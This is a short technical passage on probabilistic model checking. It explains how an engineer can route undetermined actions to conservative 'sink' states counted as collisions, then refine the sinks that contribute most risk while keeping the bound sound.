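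The engineer could use sinks in her own model too. When her verifier cannot determine where an action leads, she can send that action to a sink and count the sink as a collision. If the model checker then reports too high a risk, she can start with the sinks that contribute most to it, just as Spieker and colleagues reopen the branches with the most probability. She could use interventions to choose which variable to split at each of these sinks, and the bound would remain sound even if the choice were wrong.
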